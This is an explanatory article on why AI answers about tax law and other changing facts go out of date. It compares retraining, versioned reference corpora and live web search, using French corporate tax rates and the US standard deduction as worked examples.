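# Keeping AI answers correct when laws and facts change

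## Why a correct answer stops being correct

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce answers from patterns they learned from a very large body of text. Many people, including lawyers, now ask them about tax, tenancy and other legal matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a survey in which the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Legislatures keep changing the law, so an answer that was right last month can be wrong today even though the model is the same.

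Three stores of truth lie behind such an answer, and each goes out of date separately.

One source of outdated answers is the model's learned knowledge, which training stores in its numerical parameters. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a March 2025 cutoff has learned nothing about a tax act from July 2025, however capable it is otherwise.

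Many systems add a reference corpus, a curated collection of documents that the system treats as its authority. For a tax assistant, this might be the tax code and the tax office's guidance. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents from the corpus and gives them to the model to answer from. This is called retrieval, and it can also draw on the open web. Replacing a document in the corpus takes no retraining, but somebody has to notice that it needs replacing.

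People who test a system keep their own store of gold answers, which are the answers a test's writers recorded as correct. A factuality check is any procedure that compares a model's answer with a gold answer or a reference document. Users never see the gold answers, but developers and buyers rely on them when deciding which system to trust. Gold answers also go out of date, and *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports outdated items in a considerable portion of five widely used tests.

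Updating one store does not update the others. Suppose a tax office replaces a figure, and a company updates its reference corpus but not its test. The system now gives the correct figure, but the factuality check marks it wrong. If the company updates neither, the system gives the old figure and passes. The second case is more worrying because the test results don't show the error.

### One tax rate in five versions

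The correct answer to a question about the standard rate of French corporate income tax depends on the year. The rate is in article 219 of the general tax code, and Parliament has changed the percentage without changing the article's number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) lists the rate as 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022 onward.

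The answer "25%" is correct for an accounting year that opened on 1 January 2023 but wrong for one that opened on 1 January 2018, even if 25% is the current rate. The correct answer depends on the applicable date, the date that decides which version of a rule governs the facts in a question. The tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), published the timetable in August 2018, and DGFiP's *IS* (2018) ties each rate to the day the company's accounting year opens. A company whose year ran from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022 therefore paid 26.5% on the whole year's profit, including what it earned in 2022.

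According to the same notice, a 28% rate applied to the first €500,000 of profit in 2018 and 2019, and the standard rate applied only to the rest, which a bare list of rates would not show. Leaving aside the separate reduced rate for small firms, a company with €1 million of profit for 2018 owed €140,000 on the first half and about €166,667 on the second, or roughly €306,667 in total. A system that applied today's 25% rate would calculate €250,000, nearly €57,000 too little.

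Large companies had a timetable of their own. DGFiP's *IS* (2020) sets it out for companies with turnover of €250 million or more, after Parliament had slowed their tax cut:

| Accounting year opened in | Turnover under €250 million | Turnover of €250 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| 2019 | 31% | 33⅓% |
| 2020 | 28% | 31% |
| 2021 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| 2022 or later | 25% | 25% |

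The familiar series of rates is therefore the one for smaller companies. *Taux normal*, a table from the Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), a French research institute, lists a single rate of 31% for 1 January 2019. A reference corpus that relied on that table alone would give the wrong 2019 rate for a large company, even if all its dates were correct.

Each row of the series has an in-force period, which runs from the day a version of a rule takes effect until the day another version replaces it or the legislature repeals it. A versioned corpus is a reference corpus that stores every version of each rule with its in-force period. Such a corpus gets large. Cymbler and colleagues counted 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles in the French general tax code alone, an average of 5.69 per article. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions.

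With so many versions about, a system can err by being too modern. Recency bias is a tendency to use the newest rule or document when an older one applies, as in the answer "25%" to a question about 2018. Prior and colleagues give an example from German criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who appears drunk, without asking the judge who is on duty and available. The order was unlawful. Since 24 August 2017 the police may order such a sample themselves in certain traffic cases, so anyone who applies the present text to the March stop will call it lawful. The question never asks for historical law. The date sits in the facts, and the reader has to see that it matters. (Both research teams have built tests of whether AI systems do see it, one on French law and one on German.)

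### How rules change

The most regular source of change is the annual budget. France passes a finance act each year, and the one for 2026 came late. CMS's *Les mesures sociales de la loi de finances pour 2026*, a law firm's summary, dates the act to 19 February 2026, its publication to 20 February and its general entry into force to 21 February. An earlier text of the bill before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, applied by default to income tax due for 2025, but the final text, Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2026), applies by default to income tax due for 2026. Anyone who saved the earlier text as if it were the act would have the wrong year.

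Budgets also prolong temporary measures. France introduced an "exceptional" surtax on the profits of very large companies in 2025. It applies to about 300 companies with turnover of at least €1.5 billion, according to Boursorama's *Bénéfices des grandes entreprises* (2026). In November, Vignal reported in *Budget : le Sénat reconduit la surtaxe sur les grandes entreprises* (2026) that the Senate had voted to renew it for a third year at a lower level. The standard tax rate on these companies' profits is still 25%, but an answer that gives only that rate now leaves out the surtax.

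Inflation indexing changes the numbers without a new vote. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recalculates many thresholds and allowances every autumn, and it adjusted more than 60 provisions for tax year 2026 (IRS, 2025). One is the standard deduction, the amount that taxpayers who do not itemize deductions may subtract from their income before tax. For single filers, it rose from $12,950 in 2022 to $13,850 in 2023 and $14,600 in 2024, according to the IRS's *Standard Deduction*, an update to the agency's staff manual. Indexed figures can be missing from a corpus that holds only statutes, because the tax office publishes them elsewhere. Cymbler and colleagues left four French questions out of their scoring for this reason.

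Some rules carry their own end date. The large US tax act of July 2025, the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act, created deductions for tips, for overtime pay and for people aged 65 and over, and the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* lists all of them as effective from 2025 through 2028. An answer that describes them correctly in 2027 will need to be checked again in 2029, and the check is needed even though the end date is known, because legislatures can change it. France, for example, exempted tips from income tax and social contributions for 2022 and 2023 only, but the finance act for 2026 has now moved the final year to 2028. The same act continues a contribution on high incomes until the official accounts for a year show a budget deficit below 3% of national output, so its end date can't be entered in a database today.

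A rule may also be law for some time before it applies. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), which adapts the agency's figures to the July 2025 act, gives different dates for different changes. The larger standard deduction applies from the beginning of 2025. A larger credit for employers who provide childcare begins with tax years after 31 December 2025, while a deduction for energy-efficient commercial buildings ends for projects whose construction begins after 30 June 2026. In France, the new tables for withholding tax from wages apply from the first day of the third month after the finance act became law, which is 1 May 2026. The French versions that Cymbler and colleagues collected run as far ahead as 2031. Until such a version takes effect, the newest text in the corpus is the wrong one to use.

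The last kind of change is retroactive amendment, where a legislature alters the rule for a period that has already begun or ended. The French finance act of February 2026 raised the income at which tax begins from €11,497 to €11,600 and applied the new threshold to income tax for 2025. The separate timetable for large companies arose in a similar way. *Flash Doctrine #2019.04* (2019), a bulletin from the accounting firm RSM, records that Parliament adopted a law on 11 July 2019 replacing the planned 31% rate with 33⅓% for financial years that had begun on or after 1 January. A finance director who found a rate of 31% in February had the correct answer at the time, but the July law changed it for the same financial year.

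Facts outside the law change too, though not always in the same way. Prior and colleagues describe a study by Vladika and colleagues in which eight models often gave the older verdict on medical questions where new evidence had changed the answer. Better evidence that a treatment fails also corrects the answer for everyone who took it in the past, whereas the 2018 tax rate remains correct for 2018 unless the legislature changes it retroactively.

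### The 2025 standard deduction

Congress raised the US standard deduction retroactively. In October 2024 the IRS (2024) announced that the deduction for single filers would be $15,000 for tax year 2025. The new act became law on 4 July 2025 and raised the amount to $15,750 for every tax year beginning after 31 December 2024, so the increase covered all of 2025, including the six months that had already passed.

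Two dates now bear on the answer: the tax year in question, and the day on which someone asks.

| Tax year | Asked on 1 March 2025 | Asked on 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $14,600 | $14,600 |
| 2025 | $15,000 | $15,750 |
| 2026 | about half the 2025 amount | $16,100 |

The middle row shows the retroactive change. Both cells concern the same tax year and the same taxpayer, and each was correct on its date. The bottom row comes from an expiry clause. University of Illinois Tax School's *One Big Beautiful Bill Implements Significant Tax Package* explains that in 2026 the deduction would have fallen back to half its level, adjusted for inflation, if Congress had done nothing.

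The sums are modest for an individual. A single filer in the 22% bracket saves $165 from the extra $750. But people had planned around the earlier law, and the IRS's *Taxpayers could see a change in their 2025 tax bill or refund* (2026) notes that taxpayers may not have adjusted their withholding for changes that applied retroactively from the start of the year.

The case also shows why a versioned corpus must record when each version became law, as well as when it is in force. On a simple reading, the $15,750 version is in force from 1 January 2025. A corpus that records only this will give the right figure to anyone who asks now. But it cannot show that $15,000 was the right figure in March 2025, which a person needs to know to judge whether advice from that month was a mistake when the adviser gave it.

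The IRS did not formally remove the old amount from its list of 2025 figures until October 2025, three months after the act. It then revised the notice that removed it. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Revisions to Revenue Procedure 2025-32* (2025) describes changed numbers, a new section and a new version on the agency's website, dated 17 October. A copy from the week before was official and on the right subject, but already out of date. The October 2024 announcement is still online with its $15,000 figure, and the IRS has added a warning at the top that the page is historical and may not reflect current law. A system that splits pages into short passages before retrieval could retrieve the figure without the warning.

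### Outdated, invented or misread

An outdated answer was once correct but no longer is for the date asked about. Outdated answers need different remedies from other errors, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a single filer asks in March 2026 for the standard deduction for tax year 2025. If the system answers $15,000, the answer is outdated, because that was the amount under the law until July 2025. If it answers $15,400, the figure is fabricated, since the deduction for single filers has never been that amount. An answer of $23,625 would be a misreading of current law, because the current IRS table for 2025 lists that figure for heads of households. An answer of $16,100, the amount for 2026, would suggest recency bias rather than outdated information, because it was never the right amount for 2025.

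Fresh documents can fix the outdated answer. They do little for the misreading, where the system already had the right table, and they may worsen recency bias by adding more new text for the system to prefer. People can often catch an invented figure or citation by looking for its source and finding none. That check doesn't catch the outdated $15,000, because a real IRS page shows exactly that number.

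## The case for retraining models on current law

The most direct way to fix a model's outdated knowledge is to retrain it on text that includes the new law. The retrained model can then draw on that law when answering questions, without a search tool or document collection that someone has to keep up to date.

The case for retraining is most persuasive when an answer depends on several rules. A very large French company that asks for its tax rate, for example, needs both the 25% rate in article 219 and the surtax from a separate finance act. A system that fetches documents resembling the question may fetch only the article, whereas a model that has learned both rules can connect them. *LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) makes a similar argument about case law. Judges build on earlier judgments, so often no single document answers a legal question, and a case that looks similar may come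 from the wrong jurisdiction or period.

Learned knowledge also matters when a model can search, because the model has to recognize that a question needs a search. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the EU had set a limit at exactly that level in February 2024. The question contains no clue that the rules have changed. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) note in *Facts Fade Fast* that even a model that fetches the current document may reject it and answer from its training.

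### How new law enters a model

Developers train large models in stages (Shankar, 2026, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large amount of material scraped from the internet. The developer then adds high-quality specialist text, and finally trains the model to behave as an assistant that can reason and use tools.

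Full retraining repeats all of this with newer text. It is the most thorough method and the most expensive, since a developer has to process everything else again to add one finance act. Vladika and colleagues put the training data of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 at about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) each. Even full retraining doesn't remove the old law, because the old text is still on the internet.

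Continued training takes a finished model and trains it further on new text. This is cheaper, but learning the new text also disturbs parameters that held older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Pęzik and colleagues cite this risk and the impracticality of adapting very large models as reasons why major updates are rare. Forgetting is a serious fault in a tax assistant because audits and court cases usually concern earlier years, so a model that has learned the 25% tax rate but forgotten the earlier 33⅓% rate is no help in a dispute over 2018.

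The final stage of training, which turns a model into an assistant, can also make it worse at dating events. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) checked which date each model rated as most probable for more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. Google's Gemma 2 27B got the year right for 55% of events before it was trained as an assistant and 44% afterwards. The models tested are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in today's models.

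Model editing directly changes selected parameters so that the model produces a new fact in place of an old one. It can be quick for a single fact. Santosh and Vuong object that legal change often comes through gradual reinterpretation, which nobody can write as one fact replacing another, and that someone must first identify which stored knowledge to change. Editing causes problems even for a plain number, because replacing 26.5% with 25% corrects the answer for 2022 but makes the answer for 2021 wrong.

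*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recall superseded medical guidelines, using 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between successive versions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the older one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". When the question named the current guideline, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 71% of the time. The researchers then changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, and the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been. The models may have forgotten the older guidelines. They may instead have learned both versions but given too little weight to the year, in which case more training on old guidelines would not help much.

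### Where a model's knowledge really ends

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, but users can't tell from the date how much the model learned from the months before it. Pęzik and colleagues estimate where a model's knowledge actually ends by asking it about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 that they judged unanswerable before the event, or about seven a week. A typical question is about the final score of a tennis match.

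Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the gold answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers arrange the scores by date and run an algorithm that divides the timeline into segments, each with its own average. The algorithm penalizes each extra division, so it marks only large, lasting changes, and a sharp fall in scores is probably a cutoff.

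| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Drops detected | Cutoff stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

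All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o's last drop matches its declared cutoff, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's comes about seven months before its own. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. So its knowledge was weaker, but not absent, for events in the nearly two years before its declared cutoff.

The models also differ in how often they decline questions past the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last drop, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the rest wrong. A taxpayer who gets last year's threshold instead of a refusal has no reason to look elsewhere. Refusals also complicate the estimate, because a model that has learned to decline recent questions may be able to answer more of them than its score reflects, so the researchers count refusals separately.

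They suggest that an early drop may reflect separate phases of training. That may be right for some models, but their results show a drop in February 2023 for more than a dozen models from nine companies. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training phase in the same month. A shared cause, such as a change in the web data they all use or harder questions after that date, would explain the drop at least as well.

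### Why the latest months are thin

Text about a law accumulates for years. By the end of January, an act passed in December has had a month of commentary, while an act from 2018 has had years of guides, judgments and forum posts. A model trained in February will have both acts in its training data, but with far more discussion of the older one.

Vladika and colleagues found this pattern in medical evidence. They built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an international organization that combines studies on a medical question and often updates its conclusions. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had published more than one review for 1,535 of the questions, and the verdict had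 changed for 512 of those. These 512 questions make up MedChangeQA, and two annotators checked all of their verdicts. For example, one asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2011 review called for better studies, and the 2019 review found that the drugs may help a little.

Eight models answering from learned knowledge alone gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of the changed cases, but random guessing among the three verdicts would do so about a third of the time. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, though by less than five points out of 100. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new verdicts.

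The pattern across years is stronger evidence. On the full set, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before it. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began years earlier. One of the eight models, OLMo 2, has public training data, and the researchers counted how often each review's title appeared in it. The counts fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

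Guan and colleagues also found a gradual decline for newer guidelines rather than a sudden fall at the cutoff, and they too suggest that newer material appears less often in training data. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline for world events. Its test, FreshBench, uses forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, such as a president's approval rating on a given day. Many of the models did better on events from several years before their release than on those from the last 20 months before it. Scores were lower still for events after release. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 answered 66% of earlier questions correctly but only 43% of those from July and August 2024. However, Zhu and colleagues treat the release date as the cutoff, so part of the decline before release comes from months that the training data never covered.

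An act passed during the training period can therefore still influence a model less than the rule it replaced. A developer could give recent text more weight, and Vladika and colleagues suspect that Meta did so with Llama 3.3. But they also improved five models' scores by 3 to 16 points without retraining, by adding the first search result from a medical database to the question.

### Training methods built for law

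Researchers have looked for ways to train models on recent law without erasing what they learned from older law. An early attempt, *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024), studied models that sort legal documents, for example by topic or by the human right at issue. Developers normally shuffle the training documents, but Santosh and colleagues trained on one period at a time, oldest first, and started each round from the model produced by the previous one.

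On fixed test sets, training on documents in date order beat training on shuffled documents for three of six collections. It did worse on the other three, where the model had adapted too closely to the latest documents. Date order raised the score from 75.0 to 78.7 for UK legislation sorted into broad topics, but lowered it from 67.7 to 66.3 for EU legislation. Remedies such as mixing older documents back in, or freezing the model and training small added modules, improved results on five of the six. But the researchers tested only on documents later than the training data, because they saw limited practical need for good performance on older ones. That is reasonable for sorting new documents, but it leaves out questions about past law, such as a taxpayer's dispute over 2018.

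In LexTempus (2025), Santosh and Vuong froze GPT-2, a small, old model that had seen little law, and fed it European court judgments in date order, from the 1950s and 1960s to 2022. A small added module learns from the judgments. When prediction errors jump, which suggests that legal language has shifted, the method freezes that module and starts another, so each module covers one period of legal history.

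When a new text arrives, the system measures the distance *d* between it and the nearest group of texts that each module learned from. It then blends the modules, giving module *i* the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

With two modules at distances 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25.

On human rights judgments, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.22 with ordinary continued training and 2.46 with LexTempus. A rival method that keeps old judgments and trains on them again reached 2.45 and also produced more factually consistent paragraphs. However, it has to update the whole model, while LexTempus updates only 0.8% as many parameters.

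LexTempus chooses modules by the similarity of texts and ignores their dates, which is a weakness for tax questions. "What was the standard rate for 2018?" and the same question about 2023 are almost identical as text, so the system would probably blend nearly the same modules for both. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does use the date. It combines models trained on separate two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024, and switches off every model whose slice ends after the date of the question. This keeps later law out of the answer, but two-year slices are coarse for a tax rate that changes every year. The cutoff could also exclude a retroactive amendment if the system took the tax year as the date of the question.

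Prior and colleagues call both ChronosLex and LexTempus reactive, because they adapt only once new law has appeared in the training text.

### Laws that change between training runs

The main objection to retraining as a whole is that a legislature can change the law overnight, between any two training runs. The French finance act of February 2026, for instance, generally took effect the day after its publication.

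Supporters of retraining can reply that legislatures announce many changes well in advance. By 2018, for example, France had set out its schedule of corporate tax cuts, years before the last one took effect. Supporters can also point out that new models now arrive every few months. Two Anthropic specification pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, give release dates and cutoffs. The company announced the next version in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and it lists June 2026 for all four models in its current main range.

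| Model | Released | Training data up to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 |

The reply is partly right. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5 and added five months of text. But Fable 5 had just missed the French act, so people using the Fable series waited until September, more than six months after the act took effect, for a model that could have learned it. Fable 5.2 then added no newer law. This is common, so release dates are a poor guide to how current a model's knowledge of the law is. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, for example, gives the same January 2026 cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

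More frequent training would shorten these gaps, but it can't prevent errors from retroactive amendments. A model trained on data up to June 2025 could have correctly learned the $15,000 standard deduction for that year and still been wrong after the July act changed it.

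## The case for searching the live web

A model that can search the web doesn't need to have learned a new law in training. It could find the French finance act of February 2026 the day it was published, months before a new model would have learned it. It can also find retroactive changes, such as the July 2025 increase in the US standard deduction.

Supporters add that the web covers every subject, so nobody has to decide in advance which documents a tax assistant will need. The assistant's answers also come with links, so a user who doubts one can open the official page.

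The measured gains from search are large. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and the contents of American drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23% of open questions right without search. With its built-in search, it was right on 93.5% of the questions it answered.

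*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) popularised the use of search to answer questions about changing facts. It introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some of the answers never change, some change over several years and some change within a year, while a fourth group of questions rests on a false premise. The paper's method, FreshPrompt, sends the question to Google word for word, sorts the results from oldest to newest and gives them to the model with a few worked examples. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6% under a strict standard that rejects an answer with any false or outdated detail. The number of results mattered most. Accuracy was 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen.

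FreshPrompt puts the newest results last so that the model will give them more weight. This order suits FreshQA, whose questions are mostly about current facts, but it is unsuitable for a dispute over the 2018 tax rate.

A search-based answer takes several steps, and any of them can make the answer outdated. The model decides whether to search and writes a query. A search engine, sometimes with a second model, ranks the pages. The first model then reads some of the results and answers.

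### Deciding whether to search

Models sometimes answer from learned knowledge when they should search. Walters and colleagues cite *Look It Up* (2025), a study of built-in search tools in which four models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed a search. A question's wording may not show that a search is needed, as with the blood-lead question from Pęzik and colleagues. "Do waiters in France pay tax on tips?" contains no date and no word like "current", but the answer depends on a temporary tax exemption.

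A model could make this decision better if it knew how often an answer changes. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sort questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". They also record whether that rate is stable, which they call stationarity. A question about the date of an annual summit is stationary because the answer changes once a year. A question about who leads the Olympic medal table is non-stationary because the answer can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them.

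The RecencyQA dataset combines questions from FreshQA and two other collections with new ones that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote. The same model labelled each question 13 times, and the most frequent label became the question's class. Three other models voted on whether each question was stationary. The researchers reclassified or dropped questions where the vote conflicted with the spread of the 13 labels, which left 4,031 questions, 1,121 of them non-stationary. Human annotators who checked 240 questions agreed with the class 76% of the time, so the labels are uncertain.

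The researchers then asked six open models to classify the questions. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and the right or a neighbouring class 79% of the time. It did much worse when circumstances changed. For each non-stationary question, the researchers wrote two short contexts that called for different classes, such as one during the Games and one between them. Gemma got about 47% right in the first context and 45% in the second, but it got both right for only 14.8% of questions. If the two results were independent, the figure would be about 21%, so the model seems to keep the same class when the context changes.

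A model can use such labels by comparing the expected time until a fact changes with the age of its own knowledge. A figure that changes every year needs a search if the training cutoff was ten months ago, while a chemical symbol never does. This rule works poorly for tax law because the rate at which tax law changes often varies over time. The French corporate tax rate changed every year until 2022 and then stopped changing, and the 2025 US standard deduction changed outside its usual schedule.

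A tax assistant has good reason to search every time, because a needless search takes a few seconds and a missed one can lead to a wrong tax return. But searching only helps if the search is good. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The model got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. It did worse with two outside tools than with no search, getting 41.0% right with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo.

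### Writing the query

A query without a date tends to bring back current law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents (models that search in several rounds) on two sets of questions about Chinese law. Each set had more than 500 questions that named a year. Existing search agents wrote only 97 to 227 dated queries, while the researchers' own agent, LegalSearch-R1, wrote 502 on one set and 537 on the other.

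The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on questions covering 13 versions of the law, rewarding correct final answers. They credit this training for the dates in its queries. But the agent also had an extra tool, a local collection of dated statutes. The tool's description included a sample query with a year in it, which may have helped too.

One case shows why the date matters. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarized one in 2002 and an audio-recorded one in 2004, and both died in 2004. Under the Civil Code in force since 2021, the latest will, the recording, would prevail. The Inheritance Law in force in 2004 did not allow a recording to override a notarized will, so the 2002 will prevails. The existing agents applied the Civil Code and got the opposite result. LegalSearch-R1 first searched the web without a date and found that the rule had changed in 2021.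 It then searched its local collection for the older text, adding "2004" to the query.

The agent outperformed other systems mostly at finding exact wording. When asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, it scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text, against 63.3 for the next best system. On the other six tasks in that set, it averaged about 49, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working without search. Fan and colleagues tested only small agents, and only on Chinese law, so larger commercial systems may add dates more reliably.

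### Ranking the pages

Some search systems have a language model reorder the engine's best results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can change that order. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages. The researchers then put a false publication date in front of every passage and left the text unchanged. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 1 January 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the passage in first place. Then the model ranked them again.

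All seven models moved "newer" passages up. The average date in the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. Neighbouring passages were a year apart, so a rise of 4.8 years means the new top ten came, on average, from about five places further down. Some of the rise could be noise, because the top passages had the oldest dates and any reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer.

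A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. Llama 3 8B switched its preference in 25% of cases and Qwen2.5 72B in 9%. Larger models were generally less affected. All seven models tested are now old, but Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models, whose accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the team swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages.

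Website owners can make outdated pages look current without meaning to. Fang and colleagues note that correcting a typo may reset a page's "last updated" date. A tax blog that still gives the 2021 rate could therefore rise in the ranking after a minor edit. Even when dates are accurate, favoring new pages leads to recency bias in questions about earlier years.

### Reading and answering

Search results show a short extract, or snippet, under each link. GPT-5.6 Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its live searches. Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations identical search results, and 6.4% of the answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Weaker models open pages less often, which explains part of the gap. A more direct test gave Gemma 4 31B 50 outdated claims about footballers' clubs. It accepted 14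 of them when it had to find the player's page among the results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the same page was in the prompt.

On 8 August 2026 the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's site for his name, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes. This was wrong, because Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna cited an old article on PayPal's site, so a user who followed the link would have found an official page that appeared to confirm the wrong answer.

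Checking the links works better than this case suggests. In one part of the study, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer. A user who opened those pages would probably have noticed the error.

A model can find the right page and still answer wrongly if it has also retrieved outdated ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models current and outdated passages together, and their scores fell by at least 20%. With only outdated passages, the models scored lower than with no passages, because they gave confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have said they were unsure. Hu and colleagues measured a smaller effect. GPT-5.4 mini got 70.8% right when it saw only the correct pages and 64.6% when they added outdated ones. Newer models may handle outdated pages better, but the scoring also differs. Ouyang and colleagues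 subtract a point for a wrong answer, so each new error lowers the score more.

Accuracy fell further, to 55.6%, when Hu and colleagues mixed in new pages that were slightly off the subject, such as pages about the United States for a question about the whole world. The French tax equivalent would be a recent page about large companies, retrieved for a question about a small one.

Better search engines would still leave many errors. Hu and colleagues traced the failures of GPT-5.4 with search and found that 89% involved a problem after retrieval. Only 28% involved a problem with the query or the retrieval itself, and some failures involved both kinds.

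Walters and colleagues also examined the internals of three open models, using prompts that stated a footballer's old club and then supplied a page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club was ahead in some later layers but the old club overtook it in the final ones, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. Because the prompt named the old club, the result is most relevant when users mention an outdated rule in their question.

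### An old limit on protected savings

It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer which step failed. In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, Jenkin (2026) put a question about savings to the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026. ChatGPT said the best rate for a £25,000 lump sum was 4.5%, from either Chase or Marcus. Marcus was paying 3.75%, about £188 a year less on that sum.

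ChatGPT also said that the national compensation scheme protects deposits up to £85,000, but the limit had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. When Jenkin asked again how much was protected, ChatGPT repeated the old figure. It gave the new limit, with a link to the scheme's website, only when he asked for the source.

Jenkin blames ChatGPT's use of websites that may be out of date. That is plausible for the savings rates, which banks change often. The deposit limit error could equally have come from not searching, since £85,000 was the correct figure for years and ChatGPT gave the right one as soon as it had to produce a source. OpenAI's reply to Which? fits this explanation. It said that answers don't include later events unless the model uses tools, and it recommended selecting the search tool. That advice leaves users to decide when to search, and they may have no idea that the limit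 has changed.

### Three dates for one page

Three dates are easy to confuse when a system searches for the right version of a rule. The October 2024 IRS announcement of the $15,000 deduction has all three.

| Date | Meaning | For the IRS announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | When the owner put the page online | October 2024 |
| Crawl date | When the search engine last copied the page | Before or after the IRS added its warning, depending on the engine |
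| In-force period | When the rule on the page applied | From 1 January 2025, until the July act replaced it back to the same day |

A recent crawl shows only that the search engine's copy of a page is recent, and an old crawl can miss a correction. An engine that last copied the IRS page before the agency added its warning could still return the $15,000 figure without that warning.

Search tools can often filter by publication date. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes a strict filter for training models to forecast events without seeing the outcome. The filter sets a cut-off before the event and removes every page whose publication date is later, missing or unreadable.

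The same filter would give wrong answers about law. A search for the 2025 deduction limited to pages published by the end of June 2025 would miss the July act. A search for the 2021 French corporate rate limited to pages published in 2021 would miss the tax authority's notices of 2018 and 2020, which set out the rates in advance. Without the limit, the search would return both notices, but the 2021 rate in the 2018 notice is out of date for large companies. To choose correctly, the model has to work out from the text which years and companies each page covers, and whether a later law has replaced the rule it describes.

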